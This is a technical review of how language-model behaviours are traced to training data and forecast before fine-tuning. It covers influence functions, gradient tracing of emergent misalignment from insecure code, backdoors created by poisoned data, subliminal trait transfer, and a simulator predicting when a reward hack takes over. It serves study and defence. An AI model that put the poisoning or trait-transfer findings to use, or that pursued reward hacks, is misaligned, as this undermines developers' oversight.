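Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model and used it to predict eight new training set-ups for a 4-billion-weight model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict five others gave a larger error of 23.5 per cent. So a simple linear rule can predict an abrupt change if it accounts for how the model's answers alter its later training data. But Deng and colleagues estimated the rule from runs in which a smaller model had already found the loophole, so the simulator can predict when a known hack will take over but not which new hack a model will discover.

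## Can influence estimates trace a behaviour to its training data?

Once a model shows an unexpected behaviour, a developer may want to know which training examples produced it. Retraining the model without each example in turn would show this, but would take an enormous amount of computation. An influence estimate approximates the effect of removing an example by calculating how an output would change if that example had slightly more or less weight in training. The best current estimates predict the effect of small random removals almost perfectly, at least in models of up to about 2 billion parameters. However, they require a completed training run, and the effect of a larger change to the data is often not the sum of the effects of its parts.

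### From one example's weight to the tangent kernel

Give each training example i a *data weight* wᵢ, which multiplies its loss ℓᵢ. Ordinary training sets every data weight to 1, and setting one to 0 removes that example. Suppose that training ends at network weights θ̂ that minimize the total loss. The gradients of the individual losses then add up to zero:

Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) = 0

Now raise one data weight by a small amount ε. The sum becomes ε∇ℓᵢ, and the network weights must move until it is zero again. A movement Δθ changes the sum by about HΔθ, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The two changes have to cancel, so

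Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The output at x changes by ∇f(x) · Δθ. Writing ∇ℓᵢ as the slope of the loss with respect to the output, times ∇f(xᵢ), gives

change in f(x) ≈ −ε · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(xᵢ) · ∂ℓᵢ/∂f(xᵢ)

Statisticians developed the influence function in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. Setting ε, the change in an example's weight in the summed training loss, to −1 estimates the effect of removing that example.

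Without H⁻¹, the formula would be the tangent-kernel formula for one gradient step, with ε in place of the learning rate and the kernel taken at the trained weights. H⁻¹ adjusts for the other training examples, which constrain some weight changes more than others. In the two-point example from the introduction, suppose both labels are 1 and training includes a penalty of strength 0.1 on the size of the weights. The kernel values alone would make the first training point twice as influential on the test output as the second. The full formula makes it 32 times as influential, because the first point already provides nearly everything the second could contribute.

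The same example shows that treating a removal as a small change can produce a large error. The influence function predicts that removing the first point would lower the test output by 0.015, but the true drop is 0.246. This model is exactly linear in its network weights, so the whole error comes from assuming that the result is linear in the data weights. Removing a point is usually a much less drastic change when the training set has many thousands of points rather than two.

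### Approximations for large networks

For a network with a million weights, the Hessian H has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid computing it. Multiplying H by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, so they use repeated multiplications to find H⁻¹∇f(x) once for each query, then take its inner product with every training gradient. The derivation also assumes a convex loss with a single minimum, which neural networks do not have. To keep the inverse stable, Koh and Liang add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H, a step called damping.

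Koh and Liang tested influence estimates on a network that had only 2,616 weights and had not fully converged. The predicted and actual changes in the loss from removing a training example had a correlation of 0.86. However, they obtained the actual changes by continuing to train the already trained network without the example, which is a less demanding test than retraining from the start.

They also traced a behaviour in a simpler model, a logistic regression that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They deliberately left only four young children in the training data, three of whom had returned, and the model then misjudged many other children. For one such error, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

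*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to language models with at least 810 million weights. Its approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with a matrix that takes little compute to invert. The reimplementation in *Usable XAI* (2024) then calculates the inverse-Hessian part once per query, multiplies it by each training gradient layer by layer, and adds the results. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a proxy for retraining, which measures how the finished model would respond if it had to stay close to its current weights and outputs. Agreement with this proxy does not establish that the estimates would predict the results of actual retraining. The patterns of influence also varied considerably with model size.

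*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses linearization more directly. It replaces the trained network with its first-order expansion around the final weights, which turns the problem into a regression with the tangent kernel. It shortens the gradients by random projection, then uses a standard formula to estimate the effect of leaving out one example. To reduce the effect of chance, it repeats the calculation on several models, each trained on a random part of the data.

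*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how much error each step of TRAK adds. The leave-one-out formula adds almost none. The linearization adds an error about as large as the influence itself, so the exact ranking of examples is unreliable. Even so, examples with a strong influence remain well separated from those with a weak one, unless the projection keeps too few dimensions.

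A small classifier with 200 weights illustrates this. Examples influenced their own predictions more than unrelated ones, and the low end of the first range was 1.66 times the high end of the second. Linearization reduced this ratio only to 1.49, but projecting the gradients to a quarter of their original dimension reduced it to 0.89, so the ranges overlapped. The proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes most fine-tuning of language models.

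### Testing predictions by retraining

The standard test of an influence estimate, the linear datamodeling score, compares its predictions with real retraining:

1. Remove a random share of the training data, such as 1 per cent, and retrain the model on the rest.
2. Record the new model's loss on a test item, along with the loss that the influence estimate predicted.
3. Repeat this for many random subsets, rank them by predicted and by actual loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

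Researchers then average the correlation over many test items. A score of 1 means the estimates rank the subsets perfectly, and a score of 0 means they do no better than chance. Because the score depends only on rankings, estimates that are all ten times too large can still score well.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) scored much higher on this test than older methods. With 1 per cent of the data removed, its method scored 0.96 on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, where older methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than chance. Its predictions were also close to the actual values, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

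### Linear in the data without being linear in the network

MAGIC calculates the derivative of the final output with respect to every data weight, through the entire training run. Raising one example's data weight alters every step that uses the example, and each altered step changes the starting point of all later ones. The calculation runs backwards from the end. At each step, it combines the effect of the data weight on that step with the sensitivity of the final output to the state of training just afterwards. Adding these products over all steps gives the exact derivative, and the prediction for a new set of data weights is

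f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

where f(1) is the output of the original run.

An influence estimate is a first-order expansion in the weights on training examples, and it does not assume that the network is linear in its parameters. Linearized training has to stay accurate from the initial parameters to the final ones, whereas this expansion only has to describe the difference between two complete runs on almost the same data. The network can learn features, its kernel can change, and training can use Adam, because the derivative includes these effects.

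The diagonal linear network from earlier shows the difference. Its weights start at 0.01, so training is far from lazy, and it is trained on 100 examples with the input (2, 1), half labelled 1 and half labelled 3. The network fits the average label, 2. Removing one example labelled 3 lowers the output at the input (0, 1) by 0.0000253. The derivative through the whole run predicts a drop of 0.0000250, while the kernel at the starting weights predicts 0.0020, about 80 times too much.

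A linearization around the final weights, as in TRAK, would also get this case right, but only because all the examples have the same input. In general, removing an example can also change which features the network learns, and a kernel computed at the end of the original run cannot capture that change.

The method predicts how one particular run would have turned out, with the same starting weights and order of data, not how a fresh run would. It also requires the result of training to vary smoothly with the data weights, which many standard training procedures do not ensure. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but this ignores the influence of all data used before then. Accuracy also falls as more data is removed, and the predictions are noticeably worse at 20 per cent than at 1 per cent.

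Cost is the other limit, since each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce this for 500 queries at once. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can measure any weighted combination of queries. They chose informative combinations and estimated the individual influences from them. The table gives the scores on an image classifier trained from scratch and on a 92-million-weight language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories:

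| Model | Data removed | Exact, 500 passes | Estimate, 100 passes | Estimate, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 1% | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Image classifier | 5% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Language model | 1% | 0.995 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Language model | 5% | 0.996 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

The exact method is almost perfectly accurate for the language model, even with 5 per cent of the data removed, but it loses much of that accuracy when the number of passes is cut to a fifth.

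In principle, a developer could trace a broad disposition in a single pass by differentiating the average probability of a set of harmful answers over many prompts. Tests so far have only checked predictions of the loss on individual test items after random removals of training data. Tracing a disposition to one kind of data would require predicting the effect of removing all examples of that kind at once, which is a larger and less random change.

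### Gradients of insecure code and of harmful answers

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied a simpler measure to emergent misalignment from insecure code. They left out the Hessian and directly compared compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of layers. This makes the measure close to a tangent kernel between training examples and harmful answers.

They took two models that others had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and collected the models' clearly harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored each insecure example, and each of 6,000 matching examples of secure code, by the average similarity of its gradient to the gradients of those answers. The table gives the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, where 0.5 means that the scores do not distinguish them:

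| Model used for the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | Gradients after fine-tuning | Gradients before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral | 0.247 | 0.535 |

The link is strong in the fine-tuned Mistral model and weak in the fine-tuned Qwen model. With Mistral's answers, the Qwen gradients give the opposite of the expected result, as secure code scores higher than insecure code in about three-quarters of the pairs. Before fine-tuning, all four values are fairly close to chance, so this measure would not have singled out the insecure code in advance.

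Even the 0.865 figure is a correlation and does not establish that particular examples caused the harmful answers. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure code but not the secure code, and that alone changes the gradients of the two sets. Repeating the comparison with harmless answers from the same models would help separate this effect from a real link to the harmful answers.

A second experiment gives better causal evidence, because it involved retraining. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. They removed the top 20 per cent and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. An attack that appends an optimized string of text to harmful requests then succeeded less often:

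| Model | All data | After removal by a language-model judge | After removal by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Removing the same amount of data based on the judge's assessment of its content had little effect. Gradients can therefore identify harmful influences that are not apparent from the text. The gradients came from a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion weights that had not been trained on the data, so the signal carried over between models much better here than in the insecure-code experiment. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the gradient signal for a general loss of safety is less specific to one model than the signal for the indirect link between insecure code and harmful answers. Removing more data did not help further, and with 40 per cent removed, the attack on the Llama model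 succeeded 39 per cent of the time, about as often as with no removal.

### Influence that changes during training

An example can help a model at one stage of training and hinder it at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, tracked these changes with a version of the influence function that needs no Hessian. At each checkpoint, they sampled many slightly different sets of model parameters and measured whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together. If the losses move together, giving one example more weight lowers the loss on the other.

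A small network that learned the properties of animals and plants shows why the sign of an example's influence can change. While the network was first learning to separate animals from plants, training on the dog reduced the loss on the sparrow. Later, when the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog increased the loss on the sparrow. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern. Leaving an example out only during its period of greatest influence had a larger effect than leaving it out at other times.

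Lee and colleagues found comparable changes in Pythia, a family of open language models. Very early in training, learning opening delimiters, such as brackets, helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa, but this soon reversed. The influence between tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text began to grow after about 128 steps and peaked at around 30,000. In another experiment, giving such patterns extra weight just as the model began to learn the relevant mechanism sped up learning much more than doing so earlier.

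A total over the whole run can hide these changes. If an example lowers a loss early and raises it later, the two effects may cancel, making the example seem unimportant. The total may still correctly predict the effect of leaving the example out of the whole run, but it would poorly predict the effect of removing it partway through or moving it to a different point. MAGIC calculates a separate contribution for every step before adding them up, so one could group these contributions by stage instead.

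### Effects that do not add up

Every influence estimate above predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their individual effects. This can fail even in a perfectly linear network. In the two-point example with labels (1, 1) and no penalty, the test output is 0.5 after training on the first point alone, 0.25 after training on the second alone, and 0.5 after training on both. The second point therefore contributes 0.25 on its own but nothing when the first is present.

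The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, deals with this by averaging an example's contribution over every possible order of adding the examples. It credits the first point with 0.375 and the second with 0.125. Calculating it exactly requires training on every possible subset, so some researchers replace fine-tuning with regression on the empirical tangent kernel of the pretrained model. Shin, Rho and Kang (2026) prove in *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* that a simplified kernel can leave the prediction from the full dataset unchanged and still give seriously wrong values for individual examples. The values also depend on the predictions from all the smaller subsets, so a kernel that correctly predicts a model's answer can still be wrong about which examples were responsible for it.

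Harmless data can strengthen the effect of harmful data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect on their own. When they added clean examples of the same kind of task, the poisoned examples created a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears mainly when the prompt contains a certain trigger. They found this in language models and a small image classifier.

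Clarke and colleagues' explanation uses ridge regression, which is exactly linear in its parameters. In the poisoned data, the trigger and the task always occur together, so the regression cannot separate their associations with the unwanted trait, and the penalty on large coefficients favours linking the trait to the task. The clean data contain the task without the trait, which shifts the association to the trigger. They regard this as a simplified hypothesis. For example, it leaves out the choice of optimizer, which made a large difference in their experiments.

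An influence estimate from a run on the poisoned examples alone could therefore make them look almost harmless. In the combined run, the backdoor would depend partly on clean examples, which a search for harmful content would not find.

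## Can unintended behaviour be forecast before fine-tuning?

Gradient tracing can explain a behaviour only after training has produced it. A developer would rather know beforehand whether a dataset will change the model's behaviour more than intended. The starting model's tangent kernel should help, since it can be computed before training and gives the effect of each training example on the model's response to any other prompt. So far, forecasts made before training can sometimes rank traits or responses to prompts by how much they will change, but none reliably predicts how often the fine-tuned model will misbehave.

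### Emergent misalignment and its control

Most of the tests concern emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned aligned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf cites a rate of 20 per cent for eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent for 48 they had fixed in advance.

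In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on this version produced far less broad misalignment. The code was nearly identical in both datasets, so a forecast based on the code alone could not tell them apart, but one based on gradients could, because the gradient for an answer also depends on the request before it.

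Nadaf describes two explanations for the breadth of the effect. In the first, the model already has an internal representation of its author's character, which it uses on every topic. Insecure code is evidence about the kind of author who wrote it, so training on that code revises the representation. In the second, the breadth is a by-product of optimization, because some weight changes that help with insecure code also happen to affect unrelated answers. Both explanations require a training step on code to change answers to other prompts, but only the first requires the link between the code and those prompts to exist before fine-tuning, when a forecast could detect it.

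Screening for obviously bad data would not be enough. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The lowest-voted answers caused broad misalignment, and the highest-voted answers also did, though to a lesser degree.

### A forecast from the first update

Nadaf's first-step prediction needs one gradient for the dataset and one for each test prompt. It has three steps:

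1. Calculate the gradient of the fine-tuning loss L at the starting weights and keep only the sign of each entry, reversed. This is the direction of Adam's first update.
2. For each unrelated prompt, calculate the gradient of the margin M between a harmful answer and a harmless one.
3. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results:

R = ∇M · (−sign(∇L))

A positive R means the first update pushes the model towards the harmful answer. The formula is the sign-based kernel for Adam, applied to a whole dataset with the margin as the output. R is the forecast that correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual movement of the margins up to step 375.

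The correlation lasts for 375 steps because the part of the movement that R predicts was complete by step 20 and hardly changed afterwards, so its duration is less impressive than it sounds. Nadaf also fitted a line to the actual movements as a function of R. Its slope was 1.57 × 10⁻⁶ at step 20 and 1.60 × 10⁻⁶ at step 375. If training had kept pushing the margins at a steady rate, the slope would have grown about nineteenfold.

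The correlation also comes mostly from differences between prompts rather than between datasets. Suppose the forecasts for three prompts are 107, 53.5 and 10.7 for insecure code, and 100, 50 and 10 for the educational version. If training on either dataset moves the margins by 20, 10 and 2, both forecasts correlate perfectly with both outcomes, but the correlations don't show which dataset does more harm. The real measurements were close to this. Across prompts, the forecasts for the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

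A comparison with other kinds of text shows how little R reveals about a dataset on its own. The table gives the cosine between the first update and the gradient of the margin, which removes the effect of their sizes:

| First update based on | Cosine |
|---|---|
| A random direction | 0.000003 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with the link between request and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |

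A developer who screened datasets by this measure would reject ordinary chat before insecure code. The measure is more informative for comparing datasets with the same content. Insecure code pushed the margin harder than its educational version in 69 per cent of 75 groups of prompts, and the average difference was about 7 per cent of their shared push. This difference did not appear in the judged answers, where the models trained on the educational version did slightly worse.

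Nadaf also applied the measure to the complete weight changes of three models that other researchers had made misaligned by training them on bad medical, financial or sports advice. These changes were only one-fifth to one-seventh as aligned with the margin as the first update on insecure code, and were also less aligned with it than the first update on harmless chat. So a model can become clearly misaligned through a weight change that scores low on this measure.

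All of these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA, in which insecure code caused little misalignment. Mode-hopping is another reason for caution, because the effect of the same insecure code can change sign between pretraining checkpoints. Predicting that sign would be a much harder test of R than ranking prompts.

### Forecasts from activations

Another approach uses the model's activations instead of gradients. Activations are the numbers that the model's internal units produce for a given text. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers can find one by comparing the model's activations when it displays the trait with its activations when it does not. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses these directions to monitor and control traits. Before fine-tuning, a developer could check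 whether the activations for a dataset's answers lie further along such a direction than those for the model's own answers.

Nadaf's experiments give causal evidence that such directions affect misalignment. Nadaf ran the same answers through the unmodified model twice, with an instruction that described the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious. The differences in activations defined a small set of directions, which were largely shared across four subjects, including code. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the model without any fine-tuning raised the rate from zero to up to 45.4 per cent.

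This supports the view that the link between narrow data and broad behaviour exists before training, but it does not predict how far a particular dataset will move the model along these directions. The removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have left the model unable to play any bad character. Developers also cannot rely on monitoring a single direction. According to Nadaf, when Chen, Arditi and colleagues penalized movement along a trait's direction during training, the model acquired the trait along other directions.

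In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to forecast the rate of unwanted behaviour. They run the unmodified model on the training examples, record its activations at the last token of each example and average them. They then add this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations while it answers test questions. Their forecast is the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour.

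They tested the method on training data that produce a preference for a particular animal, place or politician without appearing to mention it. Neither a keyword search nor a language-model judge found anything suspicious in the data. The table shows how often the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 named each target, in per cent:

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
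| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecast is good for two targets, far too low for the third and in the wrong direction for the fourth. For a 32-billion-weight model, the forecast for pandas was 23.2 per cent, but training produced 63.4 per cent. The published forecasts probably make the method look more accurate than it is, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and took the best result as the prediction. Increasing α would not have corrected the Reagan forecast. In a test with 32 training examples, the rate was 18.8 per cent at α = 1, peaked at 21.4 per cent at α = 2 and fell to 3.2 per cent at α = 3, where the answers began to break down into repetitive text.

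The method did not distinguish secure from insecure code either. It forecast that 45.1 per cent of answers would be unsafe after training on secure code and 44.9 per cent after training on insecure code. The actual rates were 47.9 and 45.4 per cent, up from 40.8 per cent before training. The method's main advantage is speed, since in most comparisons it took between a tenth and a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

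A likely weakness of the average activation is that it does not depend on the error that training would correct. If a model already gave exactly the probabilities in the training data, the average gradient would be zero and training would have no systematic effect, but adding the average activation would still change the model's answers. A kernel forecast avoids this mistake because it multiplies every kernel value by the current error.

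Activations can also indicate which questions will be worst affected. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations that each test question produced before narrow fine-tuning, then used them to fit a statistical model that predicts how harmless the answers will be afterwards. On questions left out of the fit, it accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation. But fitting it requires scores from the fine-tuned model, so the method fills in missing results for that model and does not forecast a new run. Like Nadaf's correlation, it mainly shows which prompts have answers that change easily.

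### A straight line from one domain to another

The most regular relationship so far is between how often a model shows a behaviour on the subject it was fine-tuned on (in-domain) and how often it does so on other subjects (out-of-domain), both measured after training. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of different designs on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject. They measured both rates while varying the learning rate, training length, amount of data and other settings.

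They convert each rate with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. The converted rates then lie close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

For each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted all five models together with an R² of at least 0.9.

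A simple linear mechanism would produce such a line. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer whenever some internal score exceeds a threshold, and scores across answers follow a bell curve. If training raises the in-domain scores by an amount s and the out-of-domain scores by b·s, the two converted rates rise by s and b·s. The slope b would then correspond to a ratio of kernel values and stay the same however long training lasts. The data are consistent with this mechanism, but others could produce the same line.

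The results on layers also fit the linearized theory. A tangent kernel is a sum over the trainable weights, so training fewer layers changes the kernel and could change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers, unsafe behaviour spread less with the last three layers than with the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. Sycophancy, however, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay in one of the models altered the slope by at most 0.13, and mostly reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour by making the model learn less of it.

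The line is less reliable for a new model. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe behaviour. For the spread of unsafe advice from sports to medical questions, the slope was 0.16 for one model and 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. Suppose 16 per cent of a model's medical answers are unsafe when half of its sports answers are. Once 90 per cent of its sports answers are unsafe, the line predicts that 21 per cent of its medical answers will be unsafe if the slope is 0.16, and 44 per cent if the slope is 0.66.

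The prediction also requires the in-domain rate, which is available only after training. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rises as the loss on the narrow training data falls, so a forecast of that loss might serve as a rough substitute. But fitting the line requires test results from earlier models on both subjects, and anyone who has the test questions could ask the new model directly. The line is therefore more useful for choosing how to train than for discovering an unexpected behaviour.

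### Subliminal learning

The linear approximation gives a theorem about one case of unintended behaviour, subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that do not mention it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they tell a "teacher" model in an instruction that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, is fine-tuned on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. Afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

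Cloud and colleagues' theorem concerns a teacher that acquires its trait through training. The argument takes only a few lines. Teacher and student both start at weights θ₀, and the teacher takes one small gradient step on a loss L that measures the trait, with a lower loss meaning more of the trait. Its weights change by

u = −ε ∇L(θ₀)

Now give both models an unrelated input, such as a list of numbers. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs on that input. To first order, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by Ju. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

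Δ = η JᵀJ u

The effect of this on the teacher's loss is

∇L · Δ = −(η/ε) uᵀJᵀJu = −(η/ε) ‖Ju‖²

A squared length is never negative, so to first order the student's step cannot raise the teacher's loss, whatever the input. It lowers the loss unless Ju is zero, meaning the teacher's training had no first-order effect on its outputs for that input. The matrix JᵀJ contains the same gradients as the tangent kernel JJᵀ, multiplied in the opposite order. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a more detailed version of this result for networks that classify handwritten digits. In the paper's experiments, the student sees images of random noise and copies extra outputs that have nothing to do with digits, yet it still learns to recognize digits.

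### How much the theorem guarantees

A network with three weights shows how weak the guarantee can be. Suppose the teacher's update is (1, 1, 1) in some small unit and the gradient of the number output is (3, −1, −1). The teacher's number output then rises by 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The student's step is proportional to (3, −1, −1), so it moves away from the teacher on two of the three weights. The dot product of the two updates is still positive, and the student acquires a little of the trait.

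If the student trains until it matches the teacher's number output exactly, its weights move by (3, −1, −1)/11 in total, and it gains only 3 per cent as much of the trait as the teacher did. The student could recover the teacher's whole update if it also trained on inputs whose outputs depend on the weights in other ways.

The guarantee covers only the loss that the teacher trained on. If a second behaviour depends only on the middle weight, the teacher's update increases that behaviour while the student's decreases it. So if a teacher became broadly misaligned as a side effect of training on insecure code, the theorem implies that the student will not get worse at producing insecure code, but it does not establish whether the broad misalignment will transfer.

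The theorem also does not cover Adam. With signs in place of the gradient, the student's step becomes (1, −1, −1). Its dot product with the teacher's update is −1, so the student would move away from the trait. The teachers in the owl experiments do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions either, because their trait came from an instruction and their weights never changed.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, measured how much of a teacher's trait shows in the outputs a student is trained on. They trained a network to recognize both digits and clothing, then trained the teacher further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student was trained to match only the teacher's digit outputs. To forecast the transfer, they projected the teacher's weight change onto the part that affects those outputs and calculated how much of the push towards swapped labels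 remained. In a very small fully connected network, 11 per cent remained, and the student reached 41 per cent of the teacher's swap rate. In convolutional networks, almost nothing remained and almost nothing transferred. The linear calculation predicted the networks' order correctly but not the amount of transfer. Both the forecast and the transfer fell as the fully connected network became wider.

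Their experiments also show where the local approximation fails. In the version where the student copies extra outputs on random noise, raising the teacher's learning rate at first improved the student because the teacher became more accurate. The student's performance fell once the teacher's weights had moved too far.

### From one step to many

The theorem describes the student's first step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee the same alignment at the weights the student reaches later. In an exactly linear network, however, the result does extend to the whole run. After k steps with a suitably small learning rate, the student has moved by

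[I − (I − ηJᵀJ)ᵏ] u

The matrix in square brackets has no negative eigenvalues, so to first order this movement cannot raise the teacher's loss either. The student acquires each component of u at a rate set by its eigenvalue, just as errors in kernel regression decay at different rates.

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction on language models. They gave the teacher its trait by adding a known vector to its activations and trained only a corresponding vector in the student. When the outputs are probabilities, the Fisher matrix F replaces JᵀJ. It weights each direction by how strongly it changes the next-token probabilities.

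The student's first gradient pointed towards F times the teacher's vector and was poorly aligned with the vector itself. After many steps, the student recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences, provided that it learned from the teacher's full probabilities. It learned the directions with large eigenvalues first, as the formula predicts. In one run of 10,000 steps, the student's vector had a cosine of 0.969 with the prediction based on a fixed F. This is one of the closest matches between a fixed linear theory and the training of a language model, but the experiment was designed to favour the theory. The teacher's vector was small, and the student had only a few thousand trainable parameters.

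In ordinary subliminal learning, the student sees only tokens sampled from the teacher. Sampling adds noise to the gradient, with a variance of about λ/N along a direction with eigenvalue λ, where N is the number of training tokens. To recover the teacher's vector, training in effect divides the gradient by λ, which leaves a variance of about 1/(Nλ). A direction with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore needs 100 times as many tokens for the same precision. More passes through the same data cannot help, because they repeat the same noise. Chen and colleagues found that sampling new answers to the old prompts worked as well as adding new prompts, which supports this explanation.

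### Does it require LoRA or Adam?

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent and is not restricted to LoRA, but in the first detailed experiments on language models, transfer seemed to require LoRA and to fail with plain SGD. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no transfer with full fine-tuning, and none with plain SGD. They traced the failure of SGD to a few weights with very large gradients, which Adam scales down but which under SGD outweigh a weak but consistent push towards the trait.

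*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) resolves much of the disagreement. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, transfer was strong at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning.

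Plain SGD also worked with a much larger learning rate and enough distinct data. Over 4,500 steps, a rank-8 student trained with SGD acquired the preference from 100,000 distinct sequences but not from 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times. With Adam, the student acquired it even from the repeated data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer in a 160-million-weight model fully fine-tuned with plain SGD.

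| Study | Full fine-tuning | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | no transfer | transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | no transfer | no transfer |
| Feng and colleagues | transfer with far more data | transfer with enough distinct data |
| Tang and colleagues | transfer with SGD | transfer |

Transfer therefore requires neither LoRA nor Adam, though both make it easier when data are scarce. Results from models that handle both images and text partly agree. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training on 100,000 number sequences raised the log-probability of answers with the trait nearly as much at LoRA rank 256 as at rank 8. In one setting of *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), increasing the number of examples from 512 to 8,000 raised transfer from 3.2 to 9.9 percentage points, but in other settings more data did not increase transfer.

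These findings are consistent with the theorem, which predicts only the sign of a small first step. The difference between 3 and 87 per cent depends on the rest of training. Feng and colleagues suggest that the hidden preference is a simple way to fit the teacher's data, and that limits on the weight changes favour simple solutions over memorized ones. With a suitable penalty on large weight changes, a rank-256 student acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student without one.

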